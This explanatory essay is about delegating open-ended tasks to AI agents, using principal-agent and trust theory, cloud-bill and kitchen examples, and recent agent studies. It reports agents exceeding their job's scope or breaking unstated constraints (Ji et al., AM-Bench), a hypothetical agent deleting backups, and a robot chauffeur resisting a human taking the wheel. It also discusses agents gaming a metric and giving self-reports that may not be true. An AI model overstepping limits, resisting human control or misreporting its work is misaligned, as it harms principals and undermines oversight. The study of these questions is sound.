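# Trust and control when delegating open-ended tasks to autonomous AI agents

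## Delegation, open-ended tasks and AI agents

Delegation means giving another party a task and the authority to decide, within limits, how to do it. The principal is the person or organisation that hands over the task and bears the result. For most of the subject's history, the other party was a person, such as an employee, a lawyer or a builder. Economists still start from Jensen and Meckling's 1976 definition, restated in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in which a principal engages an agent to perform a service and gives the agent some decision-making authority. When the two differ in interests or information, the principal spends money on watching the agent, the agent spends money on giving assurances, and some loss remains because the agent still makes different decisions than the principal would have.

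An AI agent can now take the agent's place in this arrangement. It is a system built on an AI model that takes a series of actions, with tools or other software, to reach a goal a person has set. The model only produces output, and the surrounding software, called a harness, carries out what the model proposes. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle for agents that write and run code, in which the model proposes a command, a file edit or a call to another program, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to propose the next step. The glossary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes this cycle as gathering context, taking action and observing the outcome, and uses it to distinguish an agent from a single prompt or a fixed workflow.

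Suppose a company tells such a system to "cut our cloud bill by a fifth", meaning the monthly charge for the computers and storage it rents. The agent might begin by downloading three months of invoices, which show that databases make up 40% of the total. It then checks how busy the databases are, finds one that looks idle, and tries to shut it down. It gets an error because another program still depends on that database, so its next action differs from the one it would have taken if the shutdown had worked. Nobody wrote this sequence in advance, and the principal could hardly have done so, because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

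The usual measure of how much work an agent can take on is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that an agent has an even chance of completing. It measures how difficult a task an agent can handle, not how long the agent takes, and agents usually work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. By April 2026 the best models had reached about 17 hours, according to the One Useful Thing blog post *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026), though METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities relevant to AI research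 are still improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

Agents do worse on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, in the same update, METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents finished 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided in October. The rate varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These studies used different tasks and agents, so their figures aren't directly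 comparable. Still, most office work lacks the self-contained scope and clear success criteria that METR builds into most of its time-horizon tasks.

### Closed and open-ended tasks

"Convert these 400 files to PDF" is a closed task. The instruction determines the steps closely enough that two competent workers would do much the same thing, and anyone can check the result by counting the files and opening a few. The worker still has a few choices, such as what to name the new files and whether to keep the old ones, but the principal can settle these in one more sentence.

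An open-ended task sets a goal but leaves the steps, and often the standard of success, to whoever carries it out. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) advises people who write tests for agents to state the end result and let the agent choose the route, because long lists of steps tend to overspecify the work. A benchmark, though, has a hidden set of checks that defines success exactly. A company that asks an agent to cut its monthly cloud bill from $100,000 to $80,000 has only that target. The invoice will show whether the agent met it, but not whether the company is content with how the agent made the saving.

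Several routes lead to the number, and each has a price that does not appear on the bill:

| What the agent could do | What it might cost the company |
|---|---|
| Shut down machines that look idle | One of them runs the accounts at the end of each quarter |
| Rent smaller machines | The website slows down at busy hours |
| Move old data to cheaper storage | Staff wait hours to get a file back |
| Commit to three years with the provider in return for a discount | The company pays for capacity it may stop needing |
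| Delete old backups and activity logs | Nobody notices until a failure or an audit |

The agent also has to make choices unrelated to machines. It must decide which month to use as the starting point, whether a bill that stays the same while the business grows by a quarter counts as a success, and whether to stop after cutting the bill by a fifth or continue if it finds more savings. It can ask about any of these choices or make them itself.

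Discretion is the set of choices that the instructions leave to the agent. It differs from what *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the action space, which is everything the agent's tools and permissions let it reach. An agent with an administrator's password can reach the customer database, but an instruction to save money may not give it any authority over that database. Lawyers address this question through the doctrine of implied authority, which *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares with the computer science problem of building systems that must act on imperfectly specified objectives.

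Delegation is difficult partly because principals tend to write down only one kind of goal. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates transient goals, which the agent can set aside once it reaches them, from invariant goals, which must hold the whole time. For a driverless car, reaching the destination is a transient goal and avoiding collisions is an invariant one. "Cut the bill by a fifth" is a transient goal. The company also has invariant goals (keep the site up, never lose customer data, sign nothing long-term without the finance director), but it left them out because a human engineer on its staff would have known them.

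### Three sources of uncertainty

A principal who hands over the cloud bill does not know how things will turn out, and the reasons fall into three groups.

*Events in the world.* The provider may raise its prices, or a successful advertisement may double the traffic. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* likewise distinguishes actions under the agent's control from changes the environment imposes whatever the agent does.

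*The agent's competence.* It may misread the invoices, or write a command that shuts down the wrong machine.

The agent chooses what to do where its instructions leave the matter open. It may be able to find the saving in any of five ways and take the one the company would have forbidden. "Chooses" here means only that the agent takes one of several actions open to it.

The bill alone is not enough to tell these apart. If it is $97,000 after a month, traffic may have grown and offset the savings, or the agent may have shut down machines that were costing nothing. The agent may also have found the full $20,000 in a three-year commitment but held back because nobody had told it whether it could sign one. Discretion can lead to too much caution as well as too little. A bill of exactly $80,000 is just as inconclusive if the backups are gone.

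An experiment can separate an agent's choices from its competence by holding the task fixed and changing only the instructions. If the agent does the job properly under a full instruction but not under a vague one, lack of skill is a poor explanation. Ji and colleagues took 69 routine jobs in running software systems, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and wrote 32 versions of each instruction, 2,208 in all. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. The environment, tools and scoring stayed the same. Across five combinations of agent and model, in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which the agent acted, it touched something it should not have or went further than the job required. That range covers clear and vague wordings together,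 so some of it must be ordinary error. More tellingly, the agents' actions got sharply worse as the target became vaguer, while a warning that the consequences would reach further barely made them less willing to act.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*, come closer to a clean separation by scoring two things independently: whether the agent finished the work, and whether it kept within the limits the principal had in mind. They ran 48 tasks in a fully specified version and in six versions with something vague or missing, using five models in four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57.2 percentage points. When the constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0. The agents still mostly finished the work, but in ways the full instruction would have ruled out. This should not be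 read as disobedience, because the scoring holds agents to restrictions that, in some versions, nobody had given them. The 73-point drop instead measures how far an agent's choices land from wishes the principal never expressed, which is the concern in the cloud-bill case.

Choice is worth distinguishing from competence, although the line between them is not sharp. A sceptic could object that choice is just a form of competence, since working out what someone wants is a skill and some agents are bad at it. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, makes roughly this complaint about an OpenAI model released in November 2026, saying that it solves extremely hard problems but is extremely bad at telling what the user wanted. More skill at hard problems did not bring better judgement about the user. Adding one sentence to the instructions ("do not touch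 the backups") can remove a bad option from an agent of any ability.

Uncertainty about choice can also arise when the agent wants nothing for itself. In the classical theory, an employee's decisions drift because the employee wants an easier day or a bigger department. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* holds that an artificial agent has no such interests, but that a gap remains between what the principal wants and what the agent does, because no principal can fully specify an objective and the agent works towards what is written. Told to resolve support tickets quickly, for example, it closes them unresolved. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) describes the same risk with a client's investment instructions, where the system silently fills the gaps with learned defaults or unsupported assumptions and carries them into later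 decisions.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A budget reserve helps against rising prices, and a trial on last year's invoices gives some evidence of competence. For choices that the instructions leave open, a principal can rely on trust or control. Theorists tie trust to risk from another party's decisions. Control means having ways to monitor the task and change its course.

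### When a control preserves delegation

Any control can reduce uncertainty if it is heavy enough. In the extreme case, the company's engineer does the whole job and the agent's choices no longer matter. Whether a control is compatible with delegation depends on why people delegate. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, gives the standard answer from organisation theory, which is that principals have limited attention, expertise and information. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) adds the standard warning that delegation saves the principal's attention but becomes risky when the agent's behaviour takes a lot of effort to monitor. A control therefore defeats the purpose of delegating if it uses up the attention it was supposed to protect.

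A control therefore preserves delegation if and only if the agent must still choose the means and the principal still saves most of the effort. A script that lists every machine to shut down saves effort on the day, but it leaves the agent nothing to choose, and someone had to work out the list beforehand.

Approving every step fails because it returns too much of the effort to the principal. Suppose the cloud-bill job would take an engineer 16 hours, and the agent does it in 300 actions. If the principal needs two minutes to read each action, see what it would affect and decide, the approvals alone take ten hours, more than half the time the engineer would need. This arrangement also fails to meet the first condition, since the agent only proposes actions and the principal decides on each one. A principal could approve each action in a second, but would then save the effort only by giving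 up the check. Ji and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93% of the permission prompts they see, though the figure does not show how carefully those users read the prompts.

A company can tell an agent not to make any new commitment above $5,000 without asking. Setting this limit takes a minute, and the agent can still choose its own mix of idle machines, smaller machines and cheaper storage. Mateescu considers spending limits one sign of a well-bounded delegation, meant to keep authority in proportion to what the user understands without removing autonomy. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) generalises the idea as a "delegation envelope". Institutions approve rules rather than each act under them, so an agent can act freely inside the rules, ask at the boundary, and either refer the matter upwards or refrain outside it. When it is uncertain whether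 an action fits the rules, the required probability that it does stays the same or rises as the stakes increase. For example, resizing a test machine might require 80% and deleting a backup 99%.

Whether a spending cap preserves the delegation depends on how high the principal sets it. With a $50 cap, the agent would constantly have to request approval, and the company would be approving individual steps again. A $5,000 cap would preserve the delegation, but it would limit only spending. The agent could still delete every backup the company owns, because doing so costs nothing.

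Reviewing the finished plan can catch it. The agent works through the invoices, chooses a combination of measures and writes a two-page plan before it changes anything. The principal reads the plan for 40 minutes, strikes out the line about backups and approves the rest. Delegating the task this way still saves about 15 of the 16 hours. The saving can be larger when the result is easy to judge. One Useful Thing describes giving an agent a couple of sentences, getting back within minutes a set of charts that would have taken hours, and picking from the options.

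Plan review can also fail the test. Approving a plan that lists 300 commands amounts to approving each step individually. A short plan may leave out what the agent will do if a shutdown produces an error, which is when the next open choice arises. A principal who delegated the task because they lacked expertise may not notice a problem in the line about backups.

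## What trust theory says about uncertainty from other people's choices

Trust theory explains how people act when the result depends on what somebody else will decide. Sociologists, economists and management researchers developed it for dealings between people, and they still disagree about what trust is. Economists tend to treat it as an estimate of what the other person will do, while their critics ask what that estimate is based on. The disagreement matters for delegation because a principal who finds the estimate too low can't tell from it alone what to do next.

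### Confidence and trust

*Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, by the sociologist Niklas Luhmann (2000, first published in 1988), treats trust as a way of coping with risk. This view builds on his older idea that the world holds more possibilities than anyone can check. According to Esposito's (2024) account of that idea in *The Dilemma of Trust in the Risk Society*, people who trust know enough about the other party to do without the rest, and allow themselves a "controlled indifference" to the details. They watch whether their trust still seems justified and can withdraw it if it isn't. Distrust also simplifies the world, but with greater drawbacks. For example, trusting a lawyer lets a client buy a house in a country whose law he has never read. If he trusted nobody, he could only make deals that he understood himself.

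Most expectations about other people involve no decision, and Luhmann calls these *confidence*. Someone out for a Sunday walk expects that no car will suddenly leave the road and hit him. He doesn't weigh this risk against staying at home, and he could hardly live if he did. *Trust* begins when a person sees an alternative and takes the risk anyway. The buyer of a used car may get a bad one, and parents who leave their child with a babysitter may have picked the wrong babysitter. They could have avoided the risk by going without the car or the evening out. People blame something outside themselves when confidence fails, but when trust fails they also regret their own choice.

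Luhmann separates danger, which threatens people whatever they decide, from risk, which exists only because they decided something. The distinction does not depend on how likely the harm is. The same situation can be a danger or a risk, depending on how a person sees it. A patient may regard going to the doctor as unavoidable dependence on the medical system, or as a choice that could turn out badly. Furlong concludes in *The Conceptualization of 'Trust' in Economic Thought* that trust explains nothing where people have no choice. Someone who says "I have no choice but to trust him" would act the same way without any trust.

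A lack of trust also affects behavior differently from a lack of confidence. People who lose confidence in a system feel alienated but often keep taking part because they see no way out, while people who lack trust stop doing things. They put off seeing the doctor or, in Luhmann's example of wealthy Brazilians, invest in superfluous apartment buildings instead of industry. In delegation, people who lack trust would keep jobs they could otherwise hand over, and the benefit of delegating those jobs would be lost.

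Trust also differs from hope, which is wishing for a good outcome whatever the odds. Someone who trusts has made a decision that depends on another person's behaviour and has allowed, at least implicitly, for the possibility of regretting it.

### Trust as a bet

The sociologist Diego Gambetta edited the 1988 volume in which Luhmann's essay appeared. In a definition that Furlong quotes at length, he describes trust as a particular level of the subjective probability that another person will perform a certain action. The person who trusts forms this estimate before he can monitor the action, or regardless of whether he can ever monitor it, and the action must affect what he himself does. Parents, for example, have to decide whether to go out before they can know how the evening with the babysitter will go. A neighbour without children may also have an opinion of the babysitter, but it is only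 a prediction because the neighbour's own plans don't depend on what the babysitter does.

Trust in Gambetta's sense involves a threshold, because the estimate has to be high enough for the person to go ahead. He also described trust as "a device for coping with the freedom of others", a phrase that Allegra Lab's *Trust* takes up. Furlong, too, distinguishes other people's choices from acts of nature.

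The American sociologist James Coleman, in *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, worked out where the threshold lies. He treats the decision to trust as a bet, which a person with no liking or dislike for risk should take when

p / (1 − p) > L / G

Here p is the probability that the other party proves trustworthy, G is what the trusting person gains if so, and L is what they lose if not. The condition holds exactly when the expected gain, p × G, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − p) × L. Solving for p shows that it must exceed L / (L + G).

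One of Coleman's cases comes from Hambros, a merchant bank in London. On a Friday afternoon, a Norwegian shipowner telephoned to say that an Amsterdam shipyard would not release his ship without £200,000 in cash. A weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. Within minutes, and with nothing signed, the manager had arranged for an Amsterdam bank to pay the yard. The potential loss, L, was therefore £200,000. The potential gain, G, was the shipowner's future business, which the bank could not value so precisely. If it was worth £10,000, then L / G is 20, and the manager should agree only if he puts the chance of repayment above 20/21, or about 95.2%. At 90%, the bank's expected gain would be £9,000 and its expected loss £20,000. At 98%, they would be £9,800 and £4,000.

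The formula also shows when more information is worth having. Coleman argues that people look for information to move their estimate well away from the threshold. If the manager is sure that the true figure is between 97% and 99%, another reference will not change his decision, but if it might be 94% or 96%, one more telephone call could be very useful.

Furlong reports a version by Humphrey and Schmitz that includes the cost of safeguards, S:

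(G − S) × p > (1 − p) × L

If Hambros spends £2,000 on a contract that changes neither the shipowner's behaviour nor the size of the loss, the bank needs a higher probability that the shipowner will behave well, 96.2% instead of 95.2%. If the same £2,000 buys a claim on the ship that would recover £150,000, the loss (L) falls to £50,000 and the bank needs a probability of only 86.2%. A safeguard has to justify its cost by making good behaviour more likely or the loss smaller.

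Coleman and Luhmann disagree about small risks. Luhmann holds that trust exists only where the possible damage exceeds the advantage, since otherwise a person would just calculate and act. In Coleman's terms, this limits trust to bets worth taking only at better than even odds. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, find the same restriction in the work of the psychologist Morton Deutsch and call it arbitrary. They argue that a bigger risk requires more trust, but that the point where the possible loss exceeds the gain has no special significance.

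Another of Coleman's cases supports them. A farmer's hay baler broke with rain on the way, and a second farmer, who did not know him, baled the whole field with his own machine and asked only for the price of the gasoline. The second farmer risked an afternoon's work and some damage to his baler, though he limited the risk of damage by driving it himself. In return he could expect help in a future emergency, which might well be worth more than an afternoon's work. It would be odd if his act counted as trust only when that help was worth less than what he risked.

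Frederiksen (2017), in *Trust*, reports a more serious objection to Coleman's approach, which is that people have neither the time nor the capacity to work out such probabilities and mostly use rules of thumb. This weakens the formula more as a description of what people do than as advice about what they should do.

Furlong raises a problem that more computing power would not solve. It arises when two strangers trade once, and each gets 20 if both are honest and 10 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 15 and the honest trader 5. Honesty is the better choice when the chance that the other is honest exceeds one half. But both traders are making this calculation, so each must estimate what the other expects him to do, then what the other thinks he expects, and so on without end. A shared rule can settle the matter, as when drivers at a junction give way to traffic from the right.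 Drivers who follow the rule don't calculate the chance that each approaching driver will follow it too. Furlong concludes that some trust is a social norm and can't be expressed as a probability.

### Willingness to be vulnerable

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, the management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) define trust between two particular people at work as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to the other's actions. The trusting party expects the other to do something that matters to it, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". The trusting party must also perceive the other as acting "with volition", that is, by its own will.

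On this definition, a high probability of good behaviour is not enough for trust. An employee might work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts if a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him. That cooperation may end if the manager leaves. Gambetta could say that the employee trusts the colleague, since he rates the chance of good behaviour highly enough to cooperate. Mayer and colleagues say he does not, because the manager has removed his vulnerability to the colleague.

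To show that trust must go beyond predictability, Mayer and colleagues also give the example of a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news. The boss is perfectly predictable, yet nobody brings bad news. This example proves less than their other one, because Gambetta's definition concerns the probability of an action that helps or at least does no harm, and with this boss that probability is close to zero.

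Under the clause about monitoring, parents can still telephone home during the evening, but their willingness to go out should not depend on the call. If they would leave only with a camera running in the living room, they are relying largely on the camera. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beyond some threshold, the more people monitor and constrain someone, the less they trust that person. Barbalet, in *Trust and Its Consequences*, goes further and denies that trust is a means of control at all. People who trust accept dependence on someone else, and can learn only afterwards whether they were right to.

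Mayer and colleagues reviewed more than twenty earlier works on why people trust others, one of which listed ten qualities, and reduced the grounds for trust to three.

*Ability* means skill in a particular area. A company may trust a brilliant analyst with its figures but not with the first call to an important customer.

*Benevolence* means that the other party wants to do the trusting person good, apart from any personal gain. A mentor shows benevolence by helping a junior colleague without being required to or rewarded for it.

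*Integrity* means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. Consistency alone is not enough, because someone can consistently pursue profit at all costs.

The mentor example shows that a person can have some of the three qualities (ability, integrity and benevolence) without having them all. A junior employee is deciding whether to tell a senior manager about some mistakes. The manager knows the company well (ability) and has a reputation for fairness (integrity). But if she has no particular attachment to the employee, she may use what she learns to help the company at his expense, without breaking any principle. A kind manager who doesn't know whom to tell could damage his career by accident. Mayer and colleagues also propose that integrity matters most at the start, when a person knows little beyond the other's reputation, and that benevolence matters more as the two get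 to know each other. They present no data for this and leave it for others to test.

In *The Risk-Based View of Trust* (2004), Das and Teng distinguish two kinds of risk in alliances between firms. *Relational risk* is the risk that a partner will not cooperate in good faith. *Performance risk* is the risk that the venture will fail even though the partner cooperates fully. When two companies develop a drug together, the relational risk is that one quietly moves its best chemists to its own projects, and the performance risk is that the drug fails in trials even though everyone works hard. Das and Teng match goodwill trust to relational risk and competence trust to performance risk.

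This split isolates the uncertainty that comes from another party's intentions, but it puts a partner's lack of skill in the same category as a fall in demand. That may not matter to a company that only wants to know whether to worry about its partner's intentions, but a company that wants to reduce its risk needs to separate the two, because it can train or replace an unskilled partner but can't train or replace a market.

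### What a bare probability hides

The economist Oliver Williamson argued that "trust" adds nothing to the analysis of business dealings, because people who deal with one another commercially are just calculating risks. Castelfranchi and Falcone, two Italian researchers in cognitive science, reply that he is right, and economists should drop the word, if trust is only a subjective probability. But they think trust is more than that, because the probability has to be based on something.

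Their example is a father who worries about the boy walking his daughter home. He asks his son, who goes to the same school as the boy, what the boy is like, how he was brought up and whether he is decent. He doesn't ask about the boy's artistic talent or the colour of his car, and he doesn't ask for the probability that the boy will hurt her. They argue that a theory containing only a probability cannot explain why some facts about the boy should change that probability and others should not. Such a theory also gives the father no idea how to improve the odds.

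Part of this objection has a fair answer. Coleman stresses information, and his formula allows a person to revise p in light of evidence. At the moment of decision, p may be all that anyone needs. The objection is much stronger when someone wants to change the odds, because the same value of p can come from quite different weaknesses.

Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore break trust down into beliefs. Someone who hands over a task must believe that the other party can do it (competence), has decided to do it (willingness), and will not change its mind partway through (persistence). It also helps if the other party believes in its own ability, because they find it hard to trust someone who does not trust himself.

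Their belief about dependence is that the person who hands over the task needs the other party, or is at least better off relying on it. Dependence explains why someone would accept the risk, though it does not make success more likely. The weaker kind of dependence fits Luhmann's idea of trust best, because a person who is merely better off relying on somebody can still refuse.

These beliefs come in degrees. Castelfranchi and Falcone combine them by multiplication:

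degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Opportunity stands for the outside conditions, such as whether the tools and materials will be there. Each factor is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly the person holds the belief. Suppose a homeowner wants a new kitchen by Christmas and is considering three situations:

| Situation | Opportunity | Ability | Intention | Persistence | Degree of trust |
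|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder has little experience | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| The builder may leave for a better-paid job | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The cupboards may arrive late | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.60 |

If the homeowner knows only the last column, the three situations look the same.

### How the breakdown changes the remedy

If the homeowner holds back a third of the payment until the kitchen is finished, the persistence of the builder who may leave could rise from 0.70 to 0.95, and the total from 0.60 to 0.81. The inexperienced builder was already likely to stay, so raising his persistence from 0.95 to 0.99 brings the total to only 0.63. He needs an experienced colleague beside him, or the homeowner needs a different builder. Ordering the cupboards a month earlier might bring them sooner, but nothing the homeowner does to the builder will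 affect when they arrive.

Castelfranchi and Falcone make the same division in general terms. If the weakness is in the circumstances, the remedy is to prevent interference, set up protections or provide better infrastructure. If it is in the other party, the remedy is to work on that party's motives, skill or self-confidence. They add that people may decide differently even when the overall odds are equal. For example, someone might accept a 40% chance of failure from late deliveries but refuse the same chance from a builder's disloyalty. Coleman's formula does not account for this preference, which experimenters call betrayal aversion, a dislike of losing through another party's choice.

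Multiplying the factors assumes that they are independent, but Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that they affect one another. A capable builder whose cupboards fail to arrive may find another supplier, so low opportunity does less harm when ability is high. The products are more useful for comparing weaknesses than for predicting how many kitchens will be finished on time.

They also set a limit on acceptable damage. Under Coleman's condition, a large enough gain justifies any finite loss. In their model, a person may refuse because the possible damage would be intolerable, however unlikely it is and however large the payoff. A bank might turn down a very profitable loan if a default would force it to close.

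Another remedy is to change who bears the loss, without trying to influence the other party. The Amsterdam bank that paid the shipyard did not need to judge the shipowner, because Hambros would repay the money if he defaulted. Coleman calls someone who takes over the loss in this way a guarantor, as distinct from an adviser, who only vouches for someone. An adviser can change the estimate of p, and loses credibility if the advice was bad.

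Castelfranchi and Falcone treat safeguards of this kind as part of trust in the outcome. A person needs less trust in the other party when the surroundings are safe, and can do less monitoring when that trust is strong. They therefore distinguish strict trust, which is in the party itself, from broad trust, which is in the outcome with any controls included. Barbalet keeps trust and control apart and would not count the safeguards as trust. The dispute is partly about words, since everyone can agree that a camera makes it easier to leave the children with a babysitter one doubts. But anyone who uses a single word for both should still ask how much trust would remain if the camera failed.

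Someone who trusts too much may skip the checks, or hand over a task so open that it requires choices the other party cannot make well. Someone who trusts too little passes over good partners, waits for more proof and spends time on controls that get in the way. Castelfranchi and Falcone also warn against specifying a task in so much detail that the other party's skill and local knowledge go to waste. Their rule is to stop collecting evidence about someone when the possible improvement to the decision no longer justifies the resources needed to get more.

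### What the account assumes about the other party

Not every theorist needs all of the following assumptions. Castelfranchi and Falcone allow that the trusted party might have no mind, though they work out only the cases where it has one. Whether trust in a machine is really trust is still disputed.

- It has a choice. Several actions are open to it, and its own decision settles which one happens. Gambetta's "freedom of others" and the volition in Mayer and colleagues' definition both depend on this.
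- It has abilities that others can judge, at least roughly, before it acts, and that may not carry over from one kind of task to another.
- It forms intentions and can keep or abandon them. Without this, willingness and persistence would have nothing to describe.
- It can care about the person who trusts it. Mayer and colleagues call this benevolence. The political scientist Russell Hardin, whose view Frederiksen summarises, asks for something less warm, namely that the other party has an interest in keeping the relationship going.
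- It holds principles and can live up to them or fail to, which integrity requires.
- Payment, promises, norms and the threat of a lost reputation can change what it does. Many of the remedies for weak motives work this way.
- It remains identifiable as the same party, so that its past conduct is evidence about what it will do next.

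## Whether an AI agent makes choices in the sense trust theory needs

A principal doesn't know in advance what the other party will do. A builder may leave for a better-paid job, and an AI agent may delete a company's backups. The builder's customer can hold back a third of the payment, call his previous customers, or tell him that she is counting on him to finish before Christmas. These measures work because the builder cares about things such as money or his reputation, and an AI agent may not.

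Philosophers disagree about whether the word "trust" applies to AI agents. Some hold that people can only rely on machines. Others apply the word to anything that pursues goals, and still others think that people who seem to trust a machine are really trusting its makers or operators. Ferrario (2025) found it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate continued, and traced it to older work on trust between people, which converged on the idea that trust is reliance plus some extra factor.

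### Reliance without trust

The philosopher Annette Baier, in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), took the extra factor to be good will. In her example, someone has poisoned food in a shop. Customers may keep buying there because new security guards deter poisoners and the owner wants to protect his profits. They are then relying on fear and greed, which are compatible with ill will towards them. To trust the owner, they would have to count on him to want them not to be harmed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, relied on him without trusting him, so if he slept in one day they might be disappointed, but he would not have let them down.

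*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) applies this distinction to AI. Ryan grants that people can be confident in an AI system, believe it is competent and be vulnerable to what it does. These conditions are sufficient for trust if trust is a rational prediction. But Ryan thinks that this account describes only reliance, since it would count women as trusting a sexist employer who treats them well only because he fears legal sanctions.

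Ryan considers two candidates for what is missing. One is good will, where the trusted party is moved by the thought that somebody is counting on it. He argues that this requires feeling, and that nothing matters to a system that can't feel. The other is a commitment to do what one ought to do, which makes it appropriate to blame the trusted party if it fails. He denies that AI can bear moral responsibility, and adds that calling it trustworthy lets the companies that build it escape responsibility.

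Ryan's test for trust is whether it can be betrayed. The philosopher Herman Tavani imagined a robot chauffeur, Johnny Bot, that refuses to drive through a red light although Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital, and then resists his attempt to take the wheel. Tavani felt let down, but he thought it unfair to speak of betrayal because the robot's program did not leave it free to do otherwise, and Ryan agrees. However, *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that Baier's original wording, that someone who trusts can be betrayed "or at least let down", was looser than the version later writers adopted. If being let down is enough, showing that a machine can't betray anyone does not settle whether it can be trusted. Ryan can still say that the robot lacks the good will that Baier's kind of letting down involves, so his conclusion may stand even if his test is too strict.

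He also confines his argument to narrow AI, built for specific tasks, and describes its emotional reactions as programmed in advance. Neither description fits an agent built on a language model well. Chai and Railton (2026) explain in *Agency in Humans and AI* that general learning algorithms and large amounts of data shape such models, without explicit rules for each response. His stronger points, about feeling and responsibility, do not depend on how the responses are produced.

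Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, gives a newer argument that does not depend on feeling or blame. It concerns AI as a source of information and starts from the modest condition that a trustworthy informant presents what they believe to be true. He borrows the example of a creationist who teaches evolution accurately because her job requires it. Her pupils can rely on what she tells them, but they would feel betrayed if they found out that she does not believe it. Pritchard argues that generative AI does not understand its own output, so it is more like a thermometer than a liar and cannot meet the condition.

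This matters for delegation because agents provide information when they report on their own work, for example by saying "the backups are intact". Pritchard leaves agents open as a separate case, though he doubts that they will do better, since they extend the same models. The weakest step in his argument is from "it mimics reasoning" to "it does not reason". The works he cites for it date from 2019 to 2025, and agents now complete software tasks that take an expert many hours. That success doesn't prove that agents believe anything, but a principal who wants to know about the backups doesn't need the agent to believe its report, provided that the report would have been different if the backups were gone.

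### Trust as prediction from aims

Castelfranchi and Falcone hold that people can trust instruments and technologies as well as other people. In *Principles of Trust for MAS* (1998), they count reliance on objects and tools as the most basic, non-social form of trust. Their disagreement with Ryan about the ladder is therefore only over whether to call people's reliance on it trust.

Unlike a ladder, an AI agent has a goal, and knowing that goal helps to predict what the agent will do. A manager who has told an agent to cut the cloud bill can expect it to look for expensive machines, even if she has no idea which ones it will find. Ryan cites Mariarosaria Taddeo, a philosopher known for her work on "e-trust", or trust in digital settings, for the point that artificial agents act on criteria from their design and not on emotions. He takes this as a reason to deny that anyone can trust them.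 The same point is useful to someone who only wants to predict what an agent will do, because the agent's design is a good place to find out its goal.

In *Trust: an analysis of some aspects*, Carr gives the example of a blind woman who trusts her guide dog to get her round unfamiliar obstacles. The dog must be able to do the job and be "willing", but Carr lets willingness include having been trained, programmed or even pressured to do something, and says it does not require free will. He also requires autonomy, meaning that the trusted party must be able to do the thing or not do it, on its own. The more autonomy it has and the more there is to lose, the stronger the evidence of its trustworthiness must be.

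Recent work on AI agents has moved in the same direction. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, sets aside whether agents that gather and produce knowledge truly hold justified beliefs, arguing that their effects are what matter for ethics and safety. It proposes basing trust on properties that people can verify: demonstrated competence, falsifiable claims, and conduct that meets the standards of good inquiry. Donati (2025) rejects both dismissing trust in autonomous agents as misplaced and applying accounts of "genuine" trust to them, and argues that dealing with them has a moral complexity that relying on an inanimate object lacks.

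Safdari, in *Toward an empathy-based trust in human-otheroid relations*, objects that describing robots and AI as merely reliable fails to capture how people interact with them. That may be true, but Ryan can reply that those people are making a mistake. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, separate the question of whether people treat AI as something they can trust from the question of whether it is the right kind of thing to trust.

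A more troubling objection to basing trust on prediction is that a good record may hide how close the successes came to failing. Pritchard describes a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail on every jump. He calls it reliable but not safe, because an outcome is safe only if it could not easily have gone wrong. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, is more favorable to relying on a record, and defends the view that a sound one can justify trust in an AI system that nobody can explain.

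If the conditions of every jump stayed the same, the flawed parachute would keep opening 99 times in 100, and a jumper would have no reason to prefer another with the same figure. The flaw matters when something changes, such as the weather or the person packing it, and in open-ended tasks something nearly always changes. Suppose an agent has cut the cloud bills of 100 companies without losing a backup, and in all 100 the backup folder had the word "backup" in its name. At the next company the folder is called "old_2", so the agent's perfect record gives the company very little protection. It would be better to test the agent with renamed folders.

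### Trust in the people behind the agent

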